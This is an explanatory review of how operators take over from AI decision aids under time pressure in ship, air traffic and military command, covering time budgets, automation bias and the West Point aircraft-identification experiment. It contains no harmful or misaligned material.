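# Human takeover of AI decision aids under time pressure in military and transport command

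## What is a takeover from an AI decision aid?

A decision aid is software that assesses situations, recommends actions, and sometimes carries them out unless a person objects. Such aids are now used in military headquarters, ship control rooms and air traffic centres. The operator is the person supervising the aid, whatever their rank or job title, and generally stays responsible for noticing when it is wrong. A takeover happens when the operator replaces the aid's decision or control with their own. Engineers have studied the problem since the 1970s, and it has become pressing again as armed forces deploy AI widely. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an aid called the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

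Suppose a supervisor in a control room ashore is watching a small ferry steer itself across a harbour. The ferry's collision-avoidance aid has detected two ships and is keeping clear of both. It has missed a third vessel, a low workboat crossing from the right, and no alarm sounds, but the workboat is visible on the camera feed. If the supervisor notices it, realises that the aid will not steer clear of it, and takes the joystick soon enough, the boats pass safely.

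Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for the mental part of a takeover, which is knowing what is present, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used these three levels to guide their design of an operator display for a self-steering vessel. A supervisor who sees the workboat but assumes the aid has also detected it has perceived the danger without understanding it.

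The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still works. For the ferry, it starts when the workboat becomes visible and ends when the ferry can no longer turn or stop short of it. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners to recall emergencies in which a junior officer called them to the bridge. In the most stressful cases, the captains needed about 3.1 minutes to get there and grasp the situation, and the average time budget was 8.1 minutes. But the slowest captains put their usual emergency response at 10 minutes, longer than the average budget. These figures are recollections from crewed ships, and the captains' response time started at the call, so it excludes the time the junior officer took to notice the problem.

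### How a command setting differs from a car

A command setting is a post from which a person directs forces, vessels, aircraft or traffic through other people or machines. Most people know the takeover problem from self-driving cars, but the comparison is only partly useful because a driver has just one vehicle to control, sees the road through the windscreen and has a brake pedal underfoot.

A commander or controller often has several things to watch at once. Air traffic controllers already supervise many aircraft at a time. Christensen and colleagues report that remote operations centres for ships mostly assign one operator to one vessel today, but they expect one person or a small team to supervise many vessels eventually. The information also arrives second-hand. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that operators ashore lack the physical cues they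 would have had on board, so they depend more on the technical systems. This can make an aid's mistakes harder to catch, because the evidence against the aid may come through the same sensors that gave it bad data.

A takeover also involves a chain of authority. A watch officer calls the master, who has to arrive, listen and decide. Captains found collision cases the most stressful, although they have resolved such situations many times, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect this is because officers had called them too late. Air traffic controllers bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), but pilots fly the aircraft. Automation adds another link to the chain. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*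 describes a human master who remains in command of a fully autonomous ship while sharing responsibility for its conduct with the navigation system.

The effects are also hard to reverse. A driver in doubt can usually brake, but a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in the five minutes some captains need to respond, an airliner cannot stop in flight, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

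### Who has to say yes

Aids differ in their degree of automation, which is how much of the work they do, from highlighting information to choosing and executing an action. The best-known scale has ten levels and was drawn up in the 1970s by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. It runs from a human who does the whole job to a computer that decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, write that nobody has produced proper guidance for applying the scale to different contexts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each a different degree of automation. In their model, an aid can do nearly all the gathering and analysis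 and still leave every decision to a person.

Authority is the part that matters most for takeover. Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company, interprets Sheridan's levels in terms of authority, asking whether the automation may act without prior approval. In most command settings, the aid advises, acts after approval, or acts unless somebody vetoes it.

When an aid only advises, its advice has no effect until a person gives an order. A takeover is then an override, the simplest form of takeover, in which the operator rejects a single recommendation. If the operator does nothing, events continue as before, so two converging aircraft keep converging even though the aid has suggested a turn. Some designs avoid the choice between accepting and rejecting. GridOptions, a tool for power-grid control rooms that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, presents evidence for and against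 a range of options, so the operator has no single recommendation to override.

Some decision aids prepare an action and wait for the operator's approval, which aviation researchers call management by consent. The operator takes over by refusing approval and choosing a different action. If the operator doesn't respond, the aid doesn't act. This protects against the aid's mistakes, but the delay may be disastrous for an air defence crew facing an incoming missile. The protection also depends on the operator properly checking the proposed action before approving it. In the experiment reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents in which a clearance from air traffic control contained incompatible goals, or the flight-deck automation implemented the clearance inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time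 pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. This finding does not show how fast anyone regained control.

Under a veto arrangement, or management by exception, the aid acts unless the operator objects. The operator takes over by blocking the action before it starts or by seizing control once it is under way. At one level of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a later version, in which the supervisor gets "a restricted time to veto". The self-steering ferry also belongs here because it holds its course unless the supervisor intervenes, although it never announces that decision, which is the one that matters.

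*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, mostly because pilots wanted to stay in control. High time pressure and high workload shifted that preference towards management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the pilot objects, even though pilots have the least time to check the machine under those conditions.

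A single vessel can mix arrangements. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of the draft international code for autonomous ships, a navigation system that leaves its operating limits enters a fallback state on its own. The draft also lets a person override the system at any time and bars the system from changing the voyage plan without approval. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) reports that the finished code has applied on a non-mandatory basis since July 2026.

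*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sorts military AI into five levels and gives the human "oversight and intervention authority" at the middle one. Above that level, people exercise their authority earlier, through design, authorisation and doctrine. They no longer make judgments at the point of action, so the idea of a takeover does not apply at the top of the scale.

### With and without an alarm

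In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 gamers and navigators in charge of simulated ships, with 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant faced what the researchers call a handover, in which the automation detected the event and passed it to them, and a takeover, in which the participant had to detect the event. Since the human takes control in both, "requested takeover" and "unprompted takeover" are clearer names.

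A requested takeover depends on the system detecting a problem in its own operation, usually when some measurement crosses a threshold. Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set such thresholds too early or too late. A late alarm leaves the operator with a situation that is already going wrong, while an early one flags conflicts without accounting for what an experienced controller knows about the context. Some hazards will trigger no alarm at all, because the conventional aid works on geometry. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a flag that marks divers in the water, where a collision-avoidance system may register only open water.

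To take over unprompted, an operator must notice a problem and judge whether the aid is handling it well. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the disturbance is not handling it well. The workboat on a crossing course is an anomaly. Whether it is also an exception depends on what the ferry's aid is about to do, since an aid that is working properly might be ten seconds from turning. The supervisor can tell only from system state information, which is what the display shows about the aid itself, including its next planned action.

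Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid more than it deserves, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows an aid that is wrong. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert, as the ferry supervisor would by assuming that no alert meant no problem. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an aid's advice when it is right. When the aid gives definite advice to accept or reject, the possibilities fit in a small table, which follows Kahn and colleagues' coding.

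| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission error) | Correct rejection |

Omission errors have no cell, because there was no advice. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets and 702 comparable members of the public identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, receive advice, and then confirm or change their answer. They acknowledge that this design could not detect omission errors. Cadets' scores on such a test therefore cannot predict whether they would notice the workboat.

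The table also makes the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell look better than it is. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a commander who rejects a bad course of action still has to find a good one.

### How a takeover fails

An operator may fail to take over because they noticed nothing, which is the omission error again, or they may notice a good deal and still hold back. Dekker and Woods gathered four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot around a mock-up of a future airspace in which aircraft choose their own routes and controllers deal only with exceptions. They then gave one aircraft a radio failure. The group considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, then of only the leading aircraft, then just issuing a warning, and found an objection each time. Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to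 do anything?" The displays were static and there was no time limit, so the session cannot be used to estimate how often operators hesitate, but the participants were experienced and gave the problem their full attention.

Other takeovers come after the time budget has run out. Dekker and Woods think the veto arrangement pushes operators towards this. Early on, the evidence is too weak to justify taking authority back from the pilots, and by the time it is strong, operators can do little. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and doubt that training or experience can remove it. Their evidence is a set of small exploratory studies, but their reasoning applies easily to the ferry supervisor, who would look foolish for taking the joystick when the aid was about to turn anyway.

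An operator can also step in promptly and do the wrong thing. The controllers in the radio-failure exercise worried about this. One said that if they took charge of only a few aircraft, they might steer those aircraft toward each other.

Finally, some takeovers are unnecessary. They may cause only delay and extra work, but the consequences can be much worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Harmless cases are difficult to count. If a controller separates two aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, the record shows only that they missed each other, not whether the controller needed to act. Dekker and Woods expect this to undermine learning, because controllers who intervene earlier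 after a close call destroy the evidence of whether they needed to, and then drift back to waiting longer until another close call occurs.

A single failure rate combines commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, with rejections of right advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials counted and rejected right advice in 44.4%, against 9.0% and 45.1% for the public. The combined error rates, 48% for cadets and 54% for the public, differ only modestly, even though cadets made fewer than half as many commission errors and rejected right advice about as often. The choice of denominator matters as much, because the trials behind the 3.9% include those with right advice, where a commission error is impossible. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates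 were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The aversion figures call for even more caution because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They concede that this scoring cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own judgment. The total of 516 cadet trials is also close to what the design would produce if every easy trial with AI advice were counted, so some of the "aversion" may come from cadets keeping an answer that the advice supported.

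None of these percentages measures how often people regained control in time, and a rate that did would need to be broken down in the same way. If a shipping company sets its alarms to sound earlier, it should get fewer late takeovers but more unnecessary ones, and a rate combining the two could stay the same even though both had changed.

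## How do operators supervise an aid, and what must they do to take over in time?

The supervisor of the harbour ferry mostly watches, and may go a whole shift without touching the joystick. Control rooms can organise this watching in different ways. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers self-steering ships, describes two kinds of operator on standby. A backup operator keeps assessing the navigational picture and decides whether to take over. A passive-control operator waits until the system asks for help. If everyone in the room is a passive-control operator, nobody is in a position to take over unprompted when the ferry's aid misses a workboat.

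Experiments usually test only a small part of this job. In about a third of the studies covered by the literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants responded to proposals. For instance, they picked the better of two plans for an unmanned vehicle, or accepted or rejected an advisory meant to keep aircraft apart. Such a task begins when the proposal appears, after the aid has detected that something needs doing. The results therefore cover how people accept advice, but not the monitoring that fills most of a real shift.

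### Where the operator looks

An example with invented numbers shows how much the watching matters. Suppose one supervisor monitors six ferries, checking each screen for ten seconds in turn. If a workboat appears at a random moment, the supervisor takes about 21 seconds on average to first see it, and up to 50 seconds if it appears just after they have looked away. With a time budget of 20 seconds, the supervisor would not see half of these hazards until the time had run out.

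Real operators look where they expect to learn something, rather than in rotation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) summarises theories of monitoring in which people are more likely to attend to information they expect to be valuable. This is a sensible way to direct attention on average, but it means that the more reliable an aid is, the less its supervisor expects to learn from its screen. After watching 500 correct manoeuvres, a supervisor has good reason to look elsewhere during the next one, even if the aid is about to get it wrong.

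An aid can also take up attention that the operator needs for the situation. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, had ten employees of a defence simulation company guard a sensitive site against intruders, attacks and false alarms. Participants directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle on a map display. A quiet session had five threats in ten minutes, one after another, and a busy session had 14, some of them at once. Everyone did both kinds of session with and without an assistant built on OpenAI language models. The assistant suggested the next step in writing, usually within about ten seconds of a change in the situation, and answered typed questions. Participants could ignore it.

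The research team judged most of the suggestions credible but did not score them for accuracy. The assistant made some clear errors. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water, and told one participant that more armed units were available when there was only one.

Credible advice did not improve performance in busy sessions, where participants resolved 41% of threats with the assistant and 42% without it, and responded no faster. They also sent a unit to investigate only 67% of threats with the assistant, compared with 84% without it, a difference of about two threats out of 14. The assistant probably drew their attention away from the map. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window and roughly a quarter less time looking at the map, even though they typed only about one substantive question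 per session. Response times don't reflect the drop in investigations, because a threat that nobody investigates has no investigation time.

Ten novices doing a simple task provide weak evidence, and Price and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for anyone to need the advice. The models date from 2024, and a current one would probably invent less, but the operator would have just as much to read if its advice still came as full sentences in a separate window. The participants were also in control throughout, so the experiment did not measure whether operators accept bad advice or how well they regain control. It does suggest that an adviser can hinder an operator even when its advice is mostly sound.

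### Which advice to check

Operators cannot check everything, so they have to choose which advice to check. A check is worth making when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, is greater than the loss caused by checking. If a mistake causes 100 times as much loss as a check, an aid that is wrong one time in five is worth checking, but one that is wrong one time in a thousand is not. The loss from a mistaken missile strike is large enough to justify a check at almost any error rate, if there is time.

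In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. Financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty. One group saw a basic display, and another saw a more transparent display that gave more information about the aid's reasoning.

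When more money was at stake, participants verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, but they also reported a higher workload. This is what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against the loss from a mistake. With the more transparent display, participants verified less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, and their accuracy did not change. Loft and colleagues count that as a benefit, since people reached equally good decisions with less effort. It could also mean that people accepted the aid's account of its reasoning instead of checking independently, which is reasonable only if the aid's mistakes are visible in that account.

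The effect of risk has not appeared in every study. Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues ran a similar vehicle task with 73 students and an aid that was right on 80% of missions. They raised the stakes in the same way, but participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice on high-risk missions. Instead of a calculator, participants in one block of missions could ask for a fuller display of the aid's reasoning without penalty. They did so on 39% of missions, about as often when the risk was low (37%) as when it was high (40%). In a second experiment with 88 students, where the display did not mention risk, participants asked for it on 43% of missions overall.

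Participants tended to want the fuller display for missions they found more difficult. They rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before deciding, and the ratings averaged 5.5 when they wanted the fuller display and 3.9 when they did not. People also differed widely, with 12 of the 73 never asking for the fuller display and four asking for it every time.

Choosing when to check the aid by how difficult a mission looks saves effort but can miss errors. The aid in this experiment went wrong by missing a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect, and a mission can look easy because a factor has been overlooked. If the display omits a workboat, for example, a supervisor who trusts it sees a harbour with less traffic. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, participants seemed to scrutinise the supporting information more closely when the aid gave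 no recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately when it gave one.

In all of these vehicle experiments, people decided whether to accept advice and never had to regain control. In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, they had at most 24 or 30 seconds per mission to choose between two options. An aid that is wrong on one mission in five also gives people far more reason to check it than a ship's autopilot would.

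### From the first sign to the manoeuvre

Once the aid has gone wrong, the operator must notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. On the ferry, the supervisor has to be looking at the right camera at the right time to notice the workboat. The supervisor must then work out whether the workboat is really on a collision course, whether the aid has detected it, and whether the aid is about to turn. Next, the supervisor decides whether the evidence is strong enough to take control from a system that is usually right, and whether to stop, turn or call the other boat. Acting is quick and takes only a button and a joystick, but the supervisor then has to wait for the command to cross the data link, the autopilot to disengage and the ferry to start turning. Similarly, an air traffic controller has to wait for a pilot to hear the instruction,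 acknowledge it and turn the aircraft.

The takeover succeeds if

*notice + diagnose + decide + act + wait for the system to respond < time budget.*

A heavy ship that turns slowly has to start its manoeuvre sooner than a nimble one at the same distance from the same hazard, so its operator has less time to take over.

In a requested takeover, an alarm helps the operator notice the problem sooner, but any time the system used before the alarm reduces the time the operator has left. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes an arrangement in which the system first tries to recover by itself within a set period. If the attempt fails, the operator has only the remaining time to deal with a problem that has had longer to develop.

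An operator who has only been watching responds more slowly than one who has been steering, a problem researchers call being out of the loop. A person steering by hand knows the vessel's course because they set it, and quickly notices if the vessel does something they didn't ask for. A supervisor has no recent inputs to compare with the vessel's behaviour. Wróbel and colleagues write that people's minds drift away from a supervisory task that does not need constant interaction, and that their awareness of the situation degrades over time. Supervisors take longer to notice a problem because they may be looking elsewhere or not expecting to find anything. They also take longer to diagnose it because they have to work out the traffic, the aid's mode and the aid's next move while the time left to act runs out.

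Acting is much less affected. The best evidence comes from requested takeovers in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on such takeovers, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready, for example by putting their hands on the wheel, hardly changed between scenarios. The time to the first deliberate steering or braking varied much more. In one experiment described in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic after the same kind of audible alert. They presumably spent the extra 0.9 seconds working out what the other cars were doing.

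People can also act before they have finished diagnosing the problem. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers given seven seconds to take over did so in under three on average, but had low situation awareness. Hurrying increases errors even in simple recognition tasks. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports a study in which people identified objects in road traffic under a time limit. Without AI, their average error probability was 0.15 with six or eight seconds and 0.20 with five. Participants did not take over a vehicle, but an operator who misidentifies a hazard may take over in time and still steer the wrong way.

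### Why the average is a poor guide

The total time for these steps varies from one takeover to the next, which affects how much time to budget. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that takeover times in a control room follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 25 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6. Half of the takeovers then take less than 25 seconds, about two-thirds take between 14 and 46 seconds, and a small share take much longer.

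The share of takeovers that exceed a time budget of *B* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*B*/25)/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a budget of 20 seconds, ln(20/25)/0.6 is −0.37, so about 65% of takeovers come too late. For 60 seconds, the value is 1.46, and about 7% come too late.

| Time budget | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 65% |
| 30 seconds | 38% |
| 45 seconds | 16% |
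| 60 seconds | 7% |
| 67 seconds | 5% |
| 101 seconds | 1% |

The mean takeover time in this control room is 30 seconds, which is above the median because the slow cases pull it up. If a designer allowed operators exactly that long, 38% of takeovers would fail. To reduce the failure rate to 1%, the designer would have to allow more than three times the mean. If the data link and the autopilot used up 15 seconds of a 60-second budget, the operator would have 45 seconds left and, according to the table, the share of late takeovers would more than double.

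An average also doesn't show how widely the times vary. Less variation means fewer late takeovers when the budget is longer than the median takeover time, but more when it is shorter. Suppose a second control room has the same median of 25 seconds but half the spread, so that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.3. With a 60-second budget, only about 0.2% of its takeovers would be too late. With a 20-second budget, about 77% would be, which is worse than in the first room because fewer takeovers would be fast enough to meet the deadline.

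Averages also tend to leave out the worst cases, because an operator who never notices the problem has no takeover time to include. The lognormal model has the same weakness, since it assumes that every operator eventually takes over.

The skewed shape is realistic. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in cars are typically right-skewed, and they warn that budgets based on the mean leave slower drivers without enough time. It is less realistic to assume that people take the same time whatever the budget. In one experiment they cite, drivers took 2.1 seconds on average with a five-second budget and 2.9 seconds with a seven-second one. If ship operators speed up in the same way, fewer than 65% would miss the 20-second budget, but more of those who met it would be acting on a poor diagnosis. Veitch and colleagues also set budgets of 20 and 60 seconds in their ship experiment, but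 the percentages here are calculated from assumptions, not from their results.

### What the published figures measure

The longest estimates come from merchant ships. Of the 47 master mariners who answered Wróbel and colleagues' questionnaire, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. They estimated that getting there and grasping the situation takes 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. These estimates had practically no correlation with the captains' experience.

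Captains recalled responding barely faster when they had less time. In their most recent emergency, they took 3.2 minutes to respond and had an average of 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful cases, they had about two minutes less but responded only a few seconds faster. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to every call and learn how urgent it is only when they reach the bridge. If so, the call that starts a takeover should include some indication of the time left.

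A captain also gets a briefing from the officer who called. The captains rated that handover effective in 27 of 37 most stressful cases, while they rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. An operator who takes over from software has no officer to ask and must start from the alarms and displays. But an operator in a control room is already at the console, so the captains' three minutes probably overstate the time needed there.

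Wróbel and colleagues estimate that takeover in control rooms takes around 20 seconds or more. Their two sources are *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from shore-control experiments, and a set of first experiments on highly automated inland vessels. Christensen and colleagues also cite the inland-vessel experiments, and stress that takeovers of more than 20 seconds are to be expected even in simplified scenarios. The figure therefore looks more like a minimum than a typical value, and a busy operator with several vessels should need longer. Christensen and colleagues conclude that an automated vessel should take a safe holding action, such as slowing down, to give the operator time to catch up.

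Driving research has far more data and much shorter takeover times. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average time of 2.7 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The time researchers recommend allowing for a takeover ranges from five to 15 seconds.

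| Setting | Takeover time | Time budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain called to the bridge | About 3 minutes in an emergency, up to 10 | 8.1 to 10.3 minutes on average, as recalled | Wróbel and colleagues |
| Ship control room | 20 seconds or more | None recommended | Wróbel and colleagues; Christensen and colleagues |
| Car, cases in the research literature | 2.7 seconds on average | 5 to 15 seconds recommended | Liang and colleagues |
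| Car, manufacturers' reports | 1.1 seconds on average | None recommended | Liang and colleagues |

Applying the driving figures to a command setting would be a mistake, partly because of how researchers time a takeover. They start timing at the takeover request, which leaves out the time an operator needs to notice a problem when there is no request. They also stop timing early. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, usually a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press on the brake. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested time budgets of four, eight and 12 seconds in a simulator and stopped the reaction timer when the driver pressed a button on the wheel. A ship's supervisor can also press a button quickly, but a time measured this way would leave out the work of deciding where to send the ship.

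Time budgets in the driving literature are also measured differently from the one in the ferry example. They normally run until the car, at its present speed, would reach the obstacle or other situation that the system can't handle. A driver who takes the wheel 6.9 seconds into a seven-second budget has met the budget but will still hit the obstacle. Liang and colleagues therefore define a sufficient budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. From the studies they compare, they estimate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6 seconds. Drivers need much of that buffer to brake or change lanes, whereas the budget in the ferry example already excludes the time needed to maneuver.

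The recommended time budgets for driving also depend on which budgets researchers chose to test. Of the 11 studies Liang and colleagues list as examples, eight recommend the longest budget they tested or a longer one. One tested only ten seconds and recommended ten. Another tested three, seven, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15. Such results show that the shorter budgets were worse, but not at what point more time stops helping.

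Work in a command setting differs from driving a car in ways that mostly add time to a takeover. A remote operator, for instance, may have to find the right vessel among several before starting to diagnose the problem. No fixed multiplier would convert takeover times in cars into takeover times in control rooms.

Two findings from cars probably apply beyond them, because they depend more on people than on vehicles. Some people take much longer than most to take over, and more warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to go less well when the time budget is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. For someone supervising six ferries, responding to an early request also means spending time on a vessel that does not yet need help instead of on the other five.

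## How often do military users follow a wrong recommendation?

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed about one in 12 wrong AI recommendations when they had enough information to check the answer themselves. The estimate comes from an aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, who describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It covers failures to override bad advice, and participants never had to regain control of a system.

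### The aircraft task

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They had to identify each aircraft in a series as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

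In the ten test rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful participant to identify it. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

After their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time, as was the one still in testing. That is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers, but participants had no way of knowing this.

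Cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made little difference. Members of the public changed their answers about equally often under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Paying attention to test records is a good habit, but it could not have helped anyone in this experiment. These rates are also uncertain, because the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high (14% for cadets and 23% for the public).

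### Which trials to count

In the easier rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues found error rates of 3.9% for cadets (20 of 516 trials) and 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). The advice was right in about half of these trials, and excluding those should roughly double both rates, to 7.8% and 18.0%.

The regression covers 870 trials with wrong advice and gives almost the same result. The estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but the rates are higher almost entirely because the denominator changed.

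The 8.3% figure is the better measure of how often users follow a wrong recommendation. The 3.9% figure is the share of all recommendations that misled a cadet, so it depends on how often the aid is wrong. If the same cadets used an aid that was wrong one time in 20 and caught its mistakes at the same rate, only about 0.4% of its recommendations would mislead them.

Even 8.3% may understate how easily wrong advice changes a correct judgment. The scoring counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who first chose the wrong answer and then received wrong advice that agreed with it would apparently count as having correctly rejected the advice. Only people whose first answer was right could be misled.

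Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If their first answers in the test were right as often as in practice, cadets who started with a right answer dropped it after wrong advice about 11% of the time, and members of the public did so about 35% of the time. Cadets probably did worse under time pressure, but even if half of their first answers were right, their figure would rise only to about 17%.

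| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials with wrong advice after a right first answer, rough estimate | 11–17% | 35% |

Under the same scoring, the figures for rejecting right advice are 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are almost unusable because they probably include many people whose first answer was already right. If half of the trials had right advice, both groups kept their first answer in about nine out of ten of those trials. These counts cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

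### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training probably helps, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly, compared with 0.3% of respondents to the much larger survey from which the public sample came. The cadets were also more sceptical. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

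Neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice. In the regression, only being a West Point cadet clearly mattered, and it lowered the odds of following wrong advice by about 60%. If training explains this, it does not seem to work through the knowledge and attitudes the survey measured. The cadets also differed from the other participants in several ways besides training.

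One difference is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Because each group answered in only one year, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the date from the effect of being a cadet. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little.

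The survey behind the public sample gives some reason to doubt that. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison group is the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the full survey, the predicted rate at which people changed an answer on an AI's advice was 19% for those least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29% as familiarity increased, and then fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the curve is right, three years of growing familiarity could have raised or lowered the public's rate.

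The curve reflects willingness to switch more than it reflects errors, because switching was right about as often as it was wrong. Its falling part also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an overall index of AI background that ran up to about 0.9. Respondents who had done badly during practice provide better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. The accuracy of their switches rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

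Nationality is another difference. The comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country.

The most important difference may be skill at recognising aircraft. A score of 52% on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their first answer when an extensively tested algorithm disagrees. Switching is sensible in that case, but the scoring counts it as automation bias whenever the advice is wrong. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a good reason to keep their answer, whatever they think of AI. In the larger survey, people with a perfect practice score changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

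The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly. If everyone had guessed, the number of correct answers would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the actual figure in the full public survey was 1.2. Most of the variation in the scores could therefore be luck, and adjusting for the scores would remove only a small part of the difference in skill.

If skill is the explanation, that would still be good news for armed forces, but it would favour more practice at recognising aircraft over more lessons about AI. Testing cadets on arrival and again at graduation, or giving the training to a randomly chosen half of them, would help to separate the explanations, which a comparison of cadets with the public cannot do.

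### Earlier experiments with missiles and drones

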